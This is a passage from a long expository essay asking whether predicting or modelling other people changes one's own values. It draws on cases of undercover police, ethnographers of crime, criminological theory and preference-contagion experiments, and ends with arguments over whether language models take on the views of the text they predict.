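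Money also explains much of what people call going over to the other side. The Miami Herald reports in *Agents in drug war must walk a 'fine line'* that José Irizarry, once a star of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Miami office, pleaded guilty over a scheme that took more than $9 million from undercover investigations. He needed access to the accounts and a wish to be rich, and he could have had both while despising the traffickers he met.

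The most dramatic case, from Marx's book, is a police officer in northern California who rode with the Hell's Angels motorcycle gang for a year and a half and brought about a large number of arrests. Opinion Archives' *On Gary Marx's Undercover*, a review of the book, describes his heavy drug use, alcoholism, brawling and the break-up of his family. After returning to routine work, he resigned, robbed several banks and went to prison. His misconduct continued after the undercover assignment ended, possibly because he had adopted the gang's values, but addiction, debt and the loss of a career could also lead a man to rob banks. Both the gang and the police also rewarded his conduct while he was undercover, since brawling and drug use would have gained him the gang's trust, and that trust led to the arrests his superiors wanted.

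### Officers who may have changed their minds

Joh, citing Pogrebin and Poole, writes that when undercover agents' loyalties change, their beliefs can change too, including their beliefs about whether the law is right. She also acknowledges that most agents may never deviate from their assigned roles. One of her examples is a young detective whom the New York police took straight from the academy and placed in Brooklyn's Muslim community for two years to look for extremists. He had no undercover training, and his only contact with the police was his supervisor, at first by email. At the end he testified for the prosecution in a bomb-plot trial, although one might expect an officer in those conditions to drift from his role.

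The clearest change of view in Curran's interviews came from an officer who had spent years buying drugs. He had supported prohibition, but came to think that his work harmed the vulnerable users he exploited to reach more important dealers. He called his method "weaponising empathy", because he could succeed only by understanding what motivated the people around him. This gives some support to the idea that modelling people changes what one values. But he changed his opinion of the policy after learning what enforcement did to users, whom he pitied, without adopting the dealers' view of the trade. A judge who read the same facts in a file might have changed his mind too. The officer had also caused some of the harm himself, and guilt over that would have been a strong reason to reconsider.

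Britain's Special Demonstration Squad, a secret unit of London's Metropolitan Police, should provide better evidence. From 1968 to 2008 it placed officers in political groups, often for years, and a public inquiry has been examining it since 2015. The unit's targets openly held moral and political views about war, racism or animals, which an officer might come to share without committing a crime. Garden Court Chambers' *The end did not justify the means* reports that the inquiry's chair, Sir John Mitting, found that long deployments inevitably took officers into the personal and political lives of group members. For the unit's early years, the Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Counsel to the Inquiry's Closing Statement for Tranche 1* (2023) counts 56 officers investigated, 36 written statements and 16 former undercover officers who testified in person.

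The squad's best-known case of going native is Mike Chitty, who infiltrated the animal rights movement in south London from 1983 to 1987. After the deployment, he returned to the group, socialised with its members while still a policeman, and tried to restart a relationship with one of the women, according to Powerbase's *Mike Chitty*, a page written by campaigners. He missed his friends and a lover, but it is much less clear whether he also came to believe that animals have rights. Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Report, 14 October 2024* (2024) notes that he declined to give evidence, though the inquiry planned to publish interviews he had given to an earlier police investigation.

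Other officers came just as close to their targets and went on spying. Mark Jenner, who was married with children, had a five-year relationship with an activist known as Alison, lived with her and attended her family gatherings (BBC, *United Kingdom*, 2025). She was one of the people he was monitoring. He has since told the inquiry that his behaviour was "cruel" and that his superiors accepted it (Buksh, *Met spy admits relationship was 'open secret'*). In February 2026 the inquiry heard from Donna McLean, whom Carlo Soracchi deceived into living with him for two years while he was infiltrating socialist and antifascist groups (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance, 2026). An officer who plays such a part well looks the same from outside as one who has converted, so what he does when he is free to stop is important evidence of whether his values changed.

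Only one of the squad's undercover officers, Peter Francis, has blown the whistle on it. He testified in December 2025 that two of his supervisors were racist, as Evans (2025) reports in *Met officers running spy unit 'incredibly racist', inquiry hears*. Years among antiracist activists may have strengthened his objection, though the abuse he describes would disgust many people who had never met an activist. The inquiry is not well placed to settle whether undercover work changed officers' values. Its task is to establish what the police did and whether they had good reason, and its witnesses know that the public already condemns much of what they did. An officer who had privately come to share his targets' politics would have little to gain by saying so.

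### Alice Goffman and other researchers of crime

Sociologists who live among people involved in crime are not trying to arrest them, and they usually write about their own reactions. Alice Goffman spent about six years, beginning as an undergraduate, with a group of young Black men in a poor Philadelphia neighbourhood. Many had arrest warrants and arranged their lives around avoiding the police. Her book *On the Run* (2014) ends with a long note on method in which she describes how the work affected her.

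When she moved to Princeton for graduate school, she found herself scanning the classrooms for televisions and computers she could steal if she ever needed money quickly. Though she knew the people around her were students or staff, she feared crowds of white people, and young, fit white men most of all, because they looked like the police. These changes in what she noticed and how her body reacted resemble the early steps of interpretive drift described in the previous section. They don't show that she came to approve of theft, since she stole nothing and a person can notice a computer they could steal while still thinking it wrong to take it.

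The last episode in the note took place after someone shot and killed one of her closest friends in the group, whom she calls Chuck. Another friend went out at night with a gun to look for the killer, and she drove the car. She writes that she did this because she wanted the man to die, not for research. If so, she had come to share a desire that governed how her friends responded to a killing, and she had acted on it at some risk to herself.

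Steven Lubet, a law professor at Northwestern University, argued in 2015 that Goffman had described taking part in a conspiracy to murder. Goffman replied that nobody meant the talk of revenge seriously, that the drives were a way to express grief and anger, and that she had good reason to believe nobody would get hurt. Her reply makes the episode weaker evidence of adopted values, since someone who joins a search as a mourning ritual, expecting it to fail, has not accepted a rule that killers must die. Even the version in the book has a simpler explanation than years of exposure, which is that many people with no connection to crime would want a friend's murderer dead.

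Critics also disputed the book's facts. Lubet doubted Goffman's claim that police routinely checked hospital visitors for warrants, and an anonymous document of about sixty pages listed alleged inconsistencies. The University of Wisconsin–Madison, where she taught, investigated the allegations and found no merit in them. The journalist Jesse Singal tracked down some of the people in the book, who broadly confirmed her account. But Goffman had destroyed her field notes to protect her subjects, so nobody can compare what she wrote at the time with what she remembered later. The loss of the notes matters more than the hospital dispute for the question of whether her values changed, because the notes could have shown when her reactions shifted and what was happening at the time.

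Other researchers spent long periods in similar company without coming to share its values on the points that mattered most to them. Philippe Bourgois lived for more than three years in East Harlem, New York, and befriended crack dealers, the subject of his *In Search of Respect* (1995). When some of them told him about gang rapes they had committed as teenagers, he was appalled, partly because he had come to like them. A Scottish teacher who wrote as James Patrick went undercover in a Glasgow youth gang for about four months in the 1960s and left in a hurry when the violence became too much for him. Ned Polsky, who studied pool hustlers, thought that a researcher shouldn't pretend to be a criminal at all and should decide beforehand what he would refuse to do or witness. Bourgois's case is especially useful because he had years of contact, real friendship and a detailed understanding of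 how the men justified themselves, yet he came no closer to sharing their attitude to rape.

### Learning to think that crime is acceptable

Differential association, a theory in criminology, seems to predict more conversion than this. The American sociologist Edwin Sutherland proposed it in 1939 and finalised it in 1947. He held that people learn crime as they learn anything else, by communicating with others, mainly in close personal groups. They learn techniques, such as how to start a car without a key, and what he called definitions, which are ways of seeing a law as something to obey or to break. For example, "The insurance will pay for it" is a definition favourable to stealing a car, while "He needs that car to get to work" is an unfavourable one.

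In Sutherland's theory, a person turns to crime when the favourable definitions outweigh the unfavourable ones. Contacts count for more or less according to four properties. Frequency is how often they occur, and duration is how long they last. Priority is how early in life they begin. Intensity, which he defined least exactly, covers the prestige of whoever supplies the definition and the emotions attached to that person. The idea can be written as a sum:

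excess = (total weight of definitions favourable to breaking the law) − (total weight of definitions unfavourable to it)

Each definition's weight depends on the four properties, and crime becomes likely when the excess is positive. Sutherland thought a precise account of a person would express these quantities as numbers, but he never supplied a formula and admitted that developing one would be extremely difficult.

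Critics pointed to police officers, prison guards, prison chaplains and criminologists, who spend years among offenders but few of whom become offenders themselves. The Texas Tribune's *Cracks in the Wall* counted 140 corruption cases in a United States border force of more than 40,000 officers and agents, or about one for every 285. The count leaves out routine theft and anyone never caught, so the true number is higher, but it would have to be far higher for corruption to be the usual result of the job. Judging the effect of exposure to offenders would also require the rate among similar people without it, which the count does not provide.

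Donald Cressey, Sutherland's student and later co-author, replied in 1960 that the critics had misread the theory, which concerns exposure to definitions favourable or unfavourable to crime, whoever supplies them. A burglar who tells his son never to steal gives him an unfavourable definition, and an honest mother who says a starving man may take a loaf gives her child a favourable one. A prison guard hears prisoners justify themselves, but also hears them regret what they did. His colleagues, family and training supply unfavourable definitions all day, and most of these began earlier in his life and come from people he respects.

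The reply is an accurate reading of Sutherland, but it makes the theory very hard to refute. Whether a guard stays honest or starts smuggling drugs, a defender of the theory can say afterwards that the definitions supporting his behaviour outweighed the others. Cressey recognised this problem and conceded that nobody could measure the ratio of favourable to unfavourable definitions for a real person. The embezzlers he had interviewed in prison could not say which people or remarks had taught them their excuses.

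Daniel Glaser offered a different answer in 1956, which he called differential identification. He argued that people pursue crime to the extent that they identify with someone, real or imaginary, from whose point of view it seems acceptable. A guard can listen to prisoners for thirty years without identifying with them, while a boy who has never met a gangster may identify with one in a film. This explains the honest guard without counting definitions. It also fits the undercover officers fairly well, since the woman who said that Lucy was not her had refused to identify with her own character, and the man who thought he was an addict had been unable to keep from identifying with his. But the theory risks circularity, because unless a researcher measures identification separately, and before the crime, calling it the cause may only redescribe the crime.

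### Reward, and behaviour that never comes out

Robert Burgess and Ronald Akers rewrote Sutherland's theory in 1966 in terms of reinforcement, in which rewards make behaviour more frequent. In their version, a young man steals cars because stealing has brought him money, excitement or his friends' admiration. Whether he continues depends on how large, frequent and reliable these rewards are. Definitions such as "The insurance will pay" signal that he can expect the people he is with to approve of the theft. Contact with thieves matters because they supply the rewards and the signals.

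Some evidence supports social learning theories of crime. Thomas Dishion and his colleagues filmed pairs of adolescent boys talking and recorded how each reacted when the other mentioned breaking rules. Where such talk drew laughter, the boys' delinquency tended to rise more in the following years. But boys choose their friends, and those already likely to offend may also be more likely to laugh at such talk. Travis Pratt and his colleagues (2010) pooled 133 studies of these theories and found that crime was strongly linked to having criminal associates and to attitudes favourable to crime, and more weakly linked to reinforcement and imitation. Many surveys of this kind ask people to report their friends' offences, and offenders tend to assume that their friends are like themselves, which inflates the link between crime and criminal associates.

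Patrick Bayer, Randi Hjalmarsson and David Pozen (2009) came closer to isolating the effect of exposure. They followed more than 8,000 young people held in 169 juvenile facilities in Florida and compared those who were in the same facility at different times, and so with different inmates. Time spent with peers experienced in a particular crime made young people who had already committed that crime more likely to commit it again after release. The researchers found little sign of this effect on those with no history of the crime. Exposure usually strengthened an existing disposition rather than creating one, which matches Girodo's conclusion about corrupt agents.

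Albert Bandura, a psychologist at Stanford University, showed why a learner's behavior may reveal little about what he has learned. In a 1965 experiment, 66 nursery-school children each watched one of three versions of a film in which an adult attacked a large inflatable doll, using unusual moves and phrases. In the first version, another adult then praised the attacker and gave him sweets and drinks. In the second, another adult scolded and spanked him. In the third, the attack had no consequences. Bandura then left each child alone with a similar doll. Those who had seen the punishment imitated the attack less than the others.

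Next, he offered all the children juice and stickers for showing him what the adult had done. The difference between the groups disappeared, so the children who had seen the punishment had learned the attack just as well but had not been doing it. Bandura called the two steps acquisition and performance. Observation is enough for acquisition if the child pays attention and remembers, while performance depends on what the child expects to follow. The distinction applies to any observer, although hitting a doll that is made for hitting is far from adopting a criminal's values. An undercover officer who can speak exactly like a dealer has acquired the dealer's behaviour. We can tell whether he performs it by default from how he behaves during an evening at home, when he has nothing to gain from it.

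### An observer who only predicts

Suppose a police analyst reads a drug gang's intercepted messages every working day for five years. She becomes very good at forecasting its deliveries, quarrels and punishments. She never meets a member, gains nothing when the gang prospers, and does not identify with anyone in it.

In Sutherland's theory, the messages rate high on frequency and duration but low on priority, because she was an adult when she began, and low on intensity, because she neither admires nor loves the writers. He also thought that impersonal sources such as newspapers and films played only a minor part in making people criminal. So he would expect her to change little as long as her colleagues and family keep supplying definitions unfavorable to crime. He would expect more change if the work left her no time for anyone else. On Cressey's reading, the content of the messages also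 matters. A gang whose members constantly justified robbing the weak would be worse for her than one whose members warned their younger brothers to stay out of the business.

Glaser would not expect her to adopt the gang's values as long as she does not identify with the gang. His theory leaves open whether spending five years working out how situations look to a particular dealer would itself lead her to identify with him. The case of the officer who "weaponised" empathy suggests that this kind of effort can lead at least to pity, though he met the people he pitied. Burgess and Akers would look at what she is rewarded for. Her employer rewards accurate forecasting, which should make her a better forecaster but no keener on selling drugs. If colleagues enjoy her jokes about the gang, their approval may make her more contemptuous of it. Bandura would expect her to learn a good deal, including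 how to run the business and how to excuse it, but to use none of it until she had a reason to, such as losing her job and needing money.

All of them therefore predict that the analyst keeps her values, but for different reasons, not all of which apply to a language model in pretraining. In Sutherland's theory, thirty years of earlier definitions and people outside the messages protect her. A network has neither, and everything it learns about right and wrong comes from the text. On Cressey's interpretation, the balance of definitions in that text should therefore matter a great deal, although Sutherland doubted that reading alone could do much to a person who also had a family and friends.

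Reinforcement is also hard to apply to the network. When an analyst predicts that a dealer will threaten a customer, the analyst writes a sentence in a report, which is a different act from making the threat. But in a network, as the first section explained, predicting the dealer's words and producing them are nearly the same ability, so training it to predict them also makes it better at producing them. Burgess and Akers would have to count this training as practice in the behaviour itself, though only in settings that resemble the dealer's.

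## Experiments in which people learn to predict another person's choices

In one psychology task, a volunteer predicts which of two sums of money a stranger would choose and finds out whether she was right. Later she chooses for herself by pressing the same keys. Predicting and acting are closer together here than they are for a police analyst, who forecasts a gang member's threats but never has to make any. The volunteer doesn't meet the stranger, depend on him or join his group, so friendship and membership can't explain a change in her. If her own choices still move toward his, psychologists call the shift preference contagion, a term that also covers shifts toward someone whose choices a person has only observed.

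### Choosing for a stranger

In *Learning-Induced Plasticity in Medial Prefrontal Cortex Predicts Preference Malleability* (2015), Garvert, Moutoussis and colleagues gave this task to 27 volunteers in London. Every choice was between a smaller amount of money that day and a larger amount later. In the first block, the volunteers made 100 choices for themselves. In the second, they chose for a partner and learned after each choice what the partner had picked. This block ended once they got 85% of a run of 20 right, or after 60 choices. In the third, they alternated between ten choices for themselves and ten for the partner, up to 200 in total.

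A program generated the partner's choices, though the volunteers believed that the partner was a person in a neighbouring room. The researchers had set the program to choose much more or much less patiently than the volunteer. By the third block, the volunteers' own choices had moved toward the partner's, a shift that chance alone would rarely produce (p = 0.006).

The first section described how an observer may assume that other people share her values. This design avoids that problem because the researchers knew what the partner chose and what each volunteer had preferred beforehand. The volunteers' estimates of the partner's preferences showed no significant bias toward their own, so the growing resemblance came from a change in the volunteers' preferences.

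In one of two variations on the experiment, Garvert and colleagues told volunteers that they were choosing on behalf of a computer, and the volunteers' preferences still shifted (p < 0.001). Glaser thought people take on the outlook of those they identify with, so he probably would not have expected this result.

The other variation removed the partner. Volunteers saw each pair of options as a dot on a graph, with the delay on the horizontal axis and the ratio of the two amounts on the vertical. They learned from feedback which key to press for dots on each side of an invisible line. The options and keys were the same, but the volunteers did not have to think about what anyone wanted. Their own patience did not change significantly (p = 0.55).

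The result with the graph suggests that practice giving the partner's answers is not enough to cause the shift, and that people have to work out what the options are worth to someone. However, this evidence is weaker than it looks, because a clear shift in only one group does not establish that the groups differ, and each group had fewer than 30 people.

### What a change in patience amounts to

Researchers usually describe patience with a formula for how much a delayed payment is worth now:

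V = A / (1 + kD)

A is the amount, D is the delay in days, and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means less patience. Suppose a woman with a k of 0.02 can have 10 pounds now or 20 pounds in 60 days. To her, the later payment is worth 20 / (1 + 0.02 × 60), or about 9.1 pounds, so she takes the 10. Her partner has a k of 0.005 and values the same payment at about 15.4 pounds, so he waits.

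Garvert and colleagues measured contagion as the share of the distance to the partner that a person covers, using logarithms of the discount rates:

shift = (log of own k afterwards − log of own k before) / (log of partner's k − log of own k before)

A shift of 0 means her rate has not moved, and a shift of 1 means she has fully adopted the partner's rate. Suppose, for illustration, that she moves 30% of the way. Her k falls to about 0.013, and the later 20 pounds is now worth about 11.2 pounds to her, so she waits for it.

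Her decision changed because it had been close. If the later payment were only 12 pounds, she would value it at 5.5 pounds before the experiment and 6.7 afterwards, and would take the 10 pounds both times. Contagion of this size mostly changes choices that people were nearly undecided about, so a friend who watched her handle money for a week might not notice it.

### Valuing for oneself and for others

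Garvert and colleagues think people use the same brain circuitry to value things for themselves and for others. The medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, is active in both tasks. If the same neurons calculate what 20 pounds in two months is worth to a learner and to the man whose choices she is predicting, adjusting them to fit his choices will also change her own valuations. Alternatively, she might start with her own preferences as a rough model of his and gradually build a separate one. In that case, her brain activity when valuing things for herself and for him should become less alike as she learns.

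To find out which happens, the researchers scanned another 27 volunteers, using the fact that a group of neurons usually responds less strongly when it does the same work twice in a row. As volunteers learned a new partner's preferences, this region responded less when they valued something for themselves and for the partner, one right after the other. This suggests that the two tasks now shared more neurons. Volunteers with larger increases in overlap also tended to shift their own preferences more (r = 0.54).

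To find what drove the change, the researchers compared two kinds of surprise. One is forecasting error, when the partner does something the volunteer did not predict. The other is the difference between the partner's choice and what the volunteer would have chosen. For example, a volunteer may correctly predict that her partner will wait for the 20 pounds and still find that strange. Activity in the striatum, a region involved in learning from rewards, tracked the second kind of surprise and was stronger in people who shifted more. No brain region's activity significantly tracked forecasting error.

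The striatal evidence is less secure than the change in choices, because the activity did not pass the usual correction for searching the whole brain. If the striatal finding is right, the learner changes because other people's choices conflict with a preference she already has. Pretraining, by contrast, corrects only forecasting errors. Whether a language model has comparable shared machinery is a separate question.

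The scanned volunteers had learned about a first partner before the scan, and their preferences had moved toward his. The second partner's discount rate was on the opposite side of their original rate from the first partner's. During the scan, their preferences moved toward the second partner's. Some of this change may have been a return to their original preferences as the first partner's influence wore off. Either way, the first shift was not very stable, and someone who learned to predict a long series of people with opposing tastes might end up close to where she began.

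### Larger samples, and a partner who had no clear effect

Fewer than 30 people is a small sample, but the basic finding also appeared in a much larger one. In *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016) gave a similar task to 738 people aged 14 to 24 from London and Cambridgeshire. The partner's discount rate was about ten times the participant's own or about a tenth of it. The great majority of participants shifted toward the partner's rate without going past it. Participants also became slightly more patient overall, which the researchers could not fully explain.

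*Contagion of Temporal Discounting Value Preferences in Neurotypical and Autistic Adults* (Thomas, Lockwood and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies in which each participant had two partners in turn, one more patient and one more impulsive than the participant. In the first study, with 48 non-autistic adults, participants' preferences moved toward those of both partners, though the result for the impulsive partner only just reached significance. In the second, with 98 adults, preferences again moved toward those of the patient partner but showed no significant movement toward those of the impulsive one. For the impulsive partner, a statistical comparison favoured no effect over an effect by about four to one. The second, larger study therefore only partly replicated the first.

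Thomas and colleagues had expected autistic people to be less affected, because earlier research suggested that they learn less readily about other people's preferences. The researchers compared 12 autistic adults with 12 similar participants from the second study. The autistic group predicted the partners' choices about as accurately and showed a similar amount of contagion. With so few people, the comparison could have missed a moderate difference.

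They also asked some participants in the second study what they had noticed. Only 40% had believed the partners were real people, and those who believed it did not shift significantly more than those who didn't. More than half said they had noticed their choices changing. Garvert and colleagues had suggested that most people change without being aware of it, but most people do seem to notice the change, though they may not be aware of its cause.

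### Gambles with known and unknown odds

Suzuki and colleagues reported in 2016 that people who learned about someone else's attitude to risk in gambling shifted their own attitude in the same direction. Pan, Mi and colleagues (2026), who adapted that work in *Distinct patterns of social contagion under risk and ambiguity*, say Suzuki's explanation was that implicit learning changed people's own preferences, without any deliberate decision to copy.

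Pan and colleagues had students in Beijing choose between keeping a sure amount and taking a gamble. They then showed the students the choices of two other players, one cautious and one adventurous, and asked them to predict some of those players' decisions. Their model of risk preference multiplies the chance of winning by the amount raised to a power, α:

U = p × r^α

A person with an α of 1 is neutral about risk. The cautious player had an α of 0.68 and would have accepted a sure 14.4 in place of a 50% chance of winning 40. The adventurous player had an α of 1.87 and would have wanted a sure 27.6 to give up the same chance.

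The 40 students moved toward both players, but they closed a larger share of the gap between themselves and the cautious one. In a second experiment, the researchers partly hid the odds of some gambles from 56 students. These students also took on other players' attitudes to unknown odds, but the researchers found no reliable difference between cautious and adventurous players. The researchers then registered their plans and repeated both experiments with 61 and 62 new students, using the recorded choices of real people instead of simulated choices. They found the same pattern.

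People seem to shift more easily toward patience and caution than toward impatience and risk-taking. Most adults think it sensible to be patient and cautious with money, so a participant may partly be moving toward what she already thinks she ought to do. An undercover officer among drug dealers learns to predict people whose behavior he disapproves of, so these experiments give less reason to expect him to become like them.

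There is little evidence that better predictors change more. We might expect them to if predicting people is what changes us. Thomas and colleagues tested four correlations between accuracy and contagion and found one that was significant. Pan and colleagues found none, and concluded that prediction was not the main cause of the shift. But they had excluded anyone who predicted poorly, and in the experiment with unknown odds the remaining students were soon right almost every time. With so little variation in accuracy, a real connection would have been hard to detect. Their students also watched long runs of choices before making any predictions, so watching alone may have caused the shift.

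### Not knowing what one wants

Moutoussis and colleagues explain contagion without supposing that anyone wants to conform. Most people have never worked out exactly how much a two-month delay should count. Someone who is unsure what she likes can treat another person's choices as evidence about what would suit her, much as a diner who can't decide between two dishes looks at what others have ordered. In simplified form, with all discount rates as logarithms, their model is:

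new own rate = (1 − w) × old own rate + w × partner's rate

w = s² / (s² + 2r² + o²)

Here s is how unsure she is about her own taste, o is how unsure she is about the partner's, and r is how much she thinks tastes vary among people like the two of them. If she thinks they vary a great deal, she learns little about her own taste from his choices. A shift of 30% would mean that s² made up 30% of the total. If she were completely certain of her own taste, s would be zero and she would not shift at all.

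In this model, a person who is unsure of her taste makes inconsistent choices. Participants with higher estimated uncertainty did shift more, but the method partly creates that link, because the researchers estimated uncertainty from all of a participant's choices, including those made after learning about the partner.

Reiter, Moutoussis and colleagues (2021), in *Preference uncertainty accounts for developmental effects on susceptibility to peer influence*, found that among nearly 800 people aged 14 to 24, older participants shifted slightly less toward their partners' preferences than younger ones did (r = −0.10). When retested about a year and a half later, participants had become less susceptible to this influence and more certain of their own preferences. Certainty grew most in those who had been 17 or younger at the start. Based on their model, the researchers attribute the decline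 in susceptibility to this growing certainty.

On this account, Kathleen Blee could spend a year reading racist publications without coming to share their views because she was already sure what she thought of racism. We might expect Evans-Pritchard to change more on questions he had never had to settle, such as how patient a person should be. The account also suggests that modelling others most affects learners whose preferences are not yet settled.

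### Imagining a friend, then describing oneself

*Simulating Other People Changes the Self* (Meyer, Zhao and Tamir, 2019) reported eight experiments that measured how people describe themselves, all using the same basic procedure. In the first, 185 people recalled 42 events from their own lives, such as receiving good news, and rated how good or bad each had felt. They then imagined how a friend they considered similar to themselves would feel in some of these situations, and how the average American would feel in others. Finally, they rated their own memories again.

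Participants' second ratings were closer to the ones they had given for other people. The average gap between a participant's own ratings and those for the friend fell from 11.3 points to 9.3, and the gap for the average American fell from 22.9 to 22.0. The friend's effect was specific to the memories that participants had paired with the friend, which changed more than memories they had paired with nobody. Memories paired with the average American did not change more than those paired with nobody.

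Meyer and colleagues think that people use what they know about themselves to understand someone else. For example, a woman guessing how Claire would take a rejection recalls a rejection of her own. While she is recalling it, the memory can change, and some of what she thinks about Claire gets mixed into it. Psychologists have long known that misleading information can alter a witness's memory of a crime in a similar way.

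A simpler explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has recently used. Someone who has just given Claire an 80 may give herself a similar number out of habit. Meyer and colleagues tested this by asking participants to work out some of another person's ratings and, for the rest, to click on a mark that supposedly showed the person's answer. They report that anchoring could not explain the effect. The test is not conclusive, though, because a number people thought up themselves may be a stronger anchor than one they only clicked on.

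Another of their results makes a purely social explanation doubtful. They asked 201 people to rate the physical traits of themselves, a friend and the Empire State Building, using words such as "clean" and "symmetrical". Afterwards, the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of the building had narrowed too, from 34.9 to 34.0. People don't use their own memories to imagine being a building, so some of the movement in these studies probably comes from using the same words and scale repeatedly. The effect was larger for friends, however, which suggests that repetition doesn't explain all of it.

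Meyer and colleagues still found an effect after 24 hours. *Simulation induces durable, extensive changes to self-knowledge* (Rubin-McGregor, Zhao and Tamir, 2021) repeated the memory experiment with different delays before the final ratings. It used a 100-point scale and a new group of people each time.

| Delay before the final ratings | Participants | Average gap before | Average gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
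| None | 184 | 12.65 | 10.93 |
| 24 hours | 152 | 13.24 | 12.59 |
| 48 hours | 373 | 12.79 | 12.49 |

The effect after two days is about a third of a point on a 100-point scale. It was barely significant when the researchers combined the results for the friend and the average American (p = 0.038), and not significant for either alone. The word "durable" in the paper's title somewhat overstates this. The results fit a change that mostly fades within a day, with perhaps a small effect remaining.

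Rubin-McGregor and colleagues also report that the change spreads to related traits. After considering how kind a friend is, someone may rate herself differently on "compassionate", a word she did not use for the friend. The effect also extended to translations of a trait into another language. This is some of the better evidence against anchoring, because copying a remembered number would not easily produce it.

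Schneider, Rubin-McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation Requires Activation of Self-Knowledge to Change Self-Concept*, argue that imagining others changes people only to the extent that they draw on self-knowledge. In four studies, people changed more in conditions that encouraged them to use self-knowledge. Older adults, who are less likely to use it when they think about others, changed less. If this is right, the mechanism requires a learner that already has self-knowledge, unlike a network at the start of pretraining.

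### Similar people and different people

Meyer and colleagues and Schneider and colleagues both found that similar people had more influence. Rubin-McGregor and colleagues found no difference in influence between a similar friend and the average American. Pan and colleagues found that students moved more toward players whose preferences were further from their own.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers mean different things by similarity. In the model that Moutoussis and colleagues propose, a person moves toward someone else's preferences by the distance between them multiplied by a weight, w. The weight is higher when the person feels that the other is the same kind of person, and the distance is greater when the two disagree about the particular matter. The greatest influence should therefore come from someone who seems similar in general but differs on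 the point in question. In Meyer's first study, people closed about 18% of the gap to their friend and only 4% of the gap to the average American, although the gap to the friend was half as large. Malinowski, who felt that the islanders' lives were utterly remote from his own, would have given their preferences very little weight.

Pan's result may also be partly a statistical effect. A student who happened to gamble unusually often in the first session would appear far from the cautious player, and would then seem to move a long way toward him when she returned to her normal behaviour. The same effect should have appeared with the adventurous player, but the students who started further from him hardly moved more than the others. The effect is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

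### Could something else explain the shifts?

Regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by more ordinary ones, can distort the results of any study that measures people twice. In the large study by Moutoussis and colleagues, the partner's discount rate differed from the participant's in the direction of the population average two times out of three, so people who drifted back toward the average would often have seemed to follow their partners. Garvert and colleagues avoided this problem in their scanning study by having some volunteers learn first about a more patient partner and others about a less patient one, so a general drift would have worked against the effect about as often as for it. Pan and colleagues checked whether their students had simply become more neutral about risk and found no significant sign of it.

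Participants may also guess what the researchers hope to find and try to produce it. Using a computer as the partner doesn't prevent this, though it does rule out a wish to please the partner. Paying participants according to their choices reduces the problem somewhat. Moutoussis and colleagues told participants that they would receive the money from one of their own choices, after whatever delay that choice involved, so anyone who pretended to be patient might have had to wait. People who rated their own memories and traits had no such incentive to answer accurately, so their results are more open to this objection.

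Students in Pan and colleagues' replication rarely lost track of whose turn it was. When asked after each short block whether they had been choosing, observing or predicting, they answered correctly more than 99% of the time. But a student who knows she is choosing for herself can still weigh the options in the way she has just been practising. In most of these experiments, people made the crucial choices within minutes of making or predicting someone else's. Choices made between two rounds of acting as the partner are a poor test of how a person usually chooses.

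Some researchers doubt that preferences change at all. Lee and Chung's 2022 review, *Characterization of the Core Determinants of Social Influence*, describes experiments in which people saw other players' choices just before making their own. Seeing others choose an option seems to have made it more attractive to people without changing their underlying attitude to risk, as a restaurant looks better when there is a queue outside. This explanation works less well for the discounting experiments, because volunteers choosing for themselves did not see what the partner would have picked. It could still apply to much of the influence people have on one another in daily life, and that influence would disappear once the others were out of sight.

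### From money to morals

Discount rates are an odd stand-in for values. Researchers like them because they are easy to measure and because participants can shift in either direction without doing anything wrong. Moutoussis and colleagues told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. But the villagers who call a boat owner greedy think he is in the wrong, and an anthropologist who came to agree with them would be changing a moral judgment, not just a preference.

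According to Lee and Chung, people who predicted someone else's choices have gone on to change their own, in moral decisions as well as in those about delayed rewards and gambles. The moral finding is the most relevant to the question about values, but much less research supports it than supports the finding on patience. If people change their choices because they are uncertain, contagion should be strongest on moral questions they find hard, such as how much to give to a stranger, and weak or absent where they have firm convictions.

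The experiments also end too early to show whether volunteers internalised the preferences they learned to predict. Nobody told a volunteer who had become more patient that waiting two months for an extra ten pounds was foolish, to see whether she would defend her choice or return to her old one. In a closer test of the analogy, people would learn to predict how a stranger divides money between himself and others. A month later, researchers would ask them to divide money of their own and then challenge their decision.

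## Arguments over whether a text predictor takes on what it predicts

The volunteers already had preferences before they learned to predict a stranger's choices, and those preferences then shifted. A network has no preferences when its training begins, so the experiments on people can't settle how prediction affects it. Much of the debate about language models therefore starts from how the training works. Some writers compare the network to an actress who can play anyone and remain herself. Others doubt that the network has any self apart from the roles it plays.

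### Predicting a mistake without making it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, defends a version of the first view in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), which is about the family of models behind ChatGPT. His main example is human error. Suppose a pupil always writes 54 for seven times eight. A teacher who knows him well can predict the 54 and could fill in his homework just as he would, but she still knows the answer is 56. Yudkowsky thinks pretraining puts a network in the teacher's position, because predicting which mistakes someone will make takes more knowledge than making them.

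Some text is also much harder to predict than to write. A web page might list the product of two large prime numbers, followed by the primes. Whoever wrote the list only had to multiply, but a predictor that sees the product first has to factor it. Training therefore keeps rewarding improvement after the network is as capable as the writers. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if a network given a different and harder task ended up thinking as people do.

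Several commenters on the essay accepted that prediction is not capped at human ability. One objected that this supports only a modest claim about the training task, while the essay's title makes a bold claim about what the training produces. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, also separates the training task from what it produces. It argues that a person is a predictor at the same level as a language model is, because her brain predicts what she will see and hear next, and that this doesn't stop her from having values.

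Mistakes also differ from values in that training gives a network reason to learn the right answer. Learning that seven times eight is 56 helps it predict invoices, textbooks and other pupils' homework, even if one pupil gets it wrong. Nothing similar gives it a view about how to divide a catch of fish beyond the views of the people whose text it predicts. Yudkowsky's argument shows that a predictor need not share a writer's greed, but it doesn't show that the predictor has a different attitude to greed that survives training.

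His account of errors would be hard to defend if a network that had learned to write like weak pupils could no longer give the right answers in any context. Evidence that networks predict people using steps much like people's own would weaken his conclusion about thinking.

### The actress and the drunk

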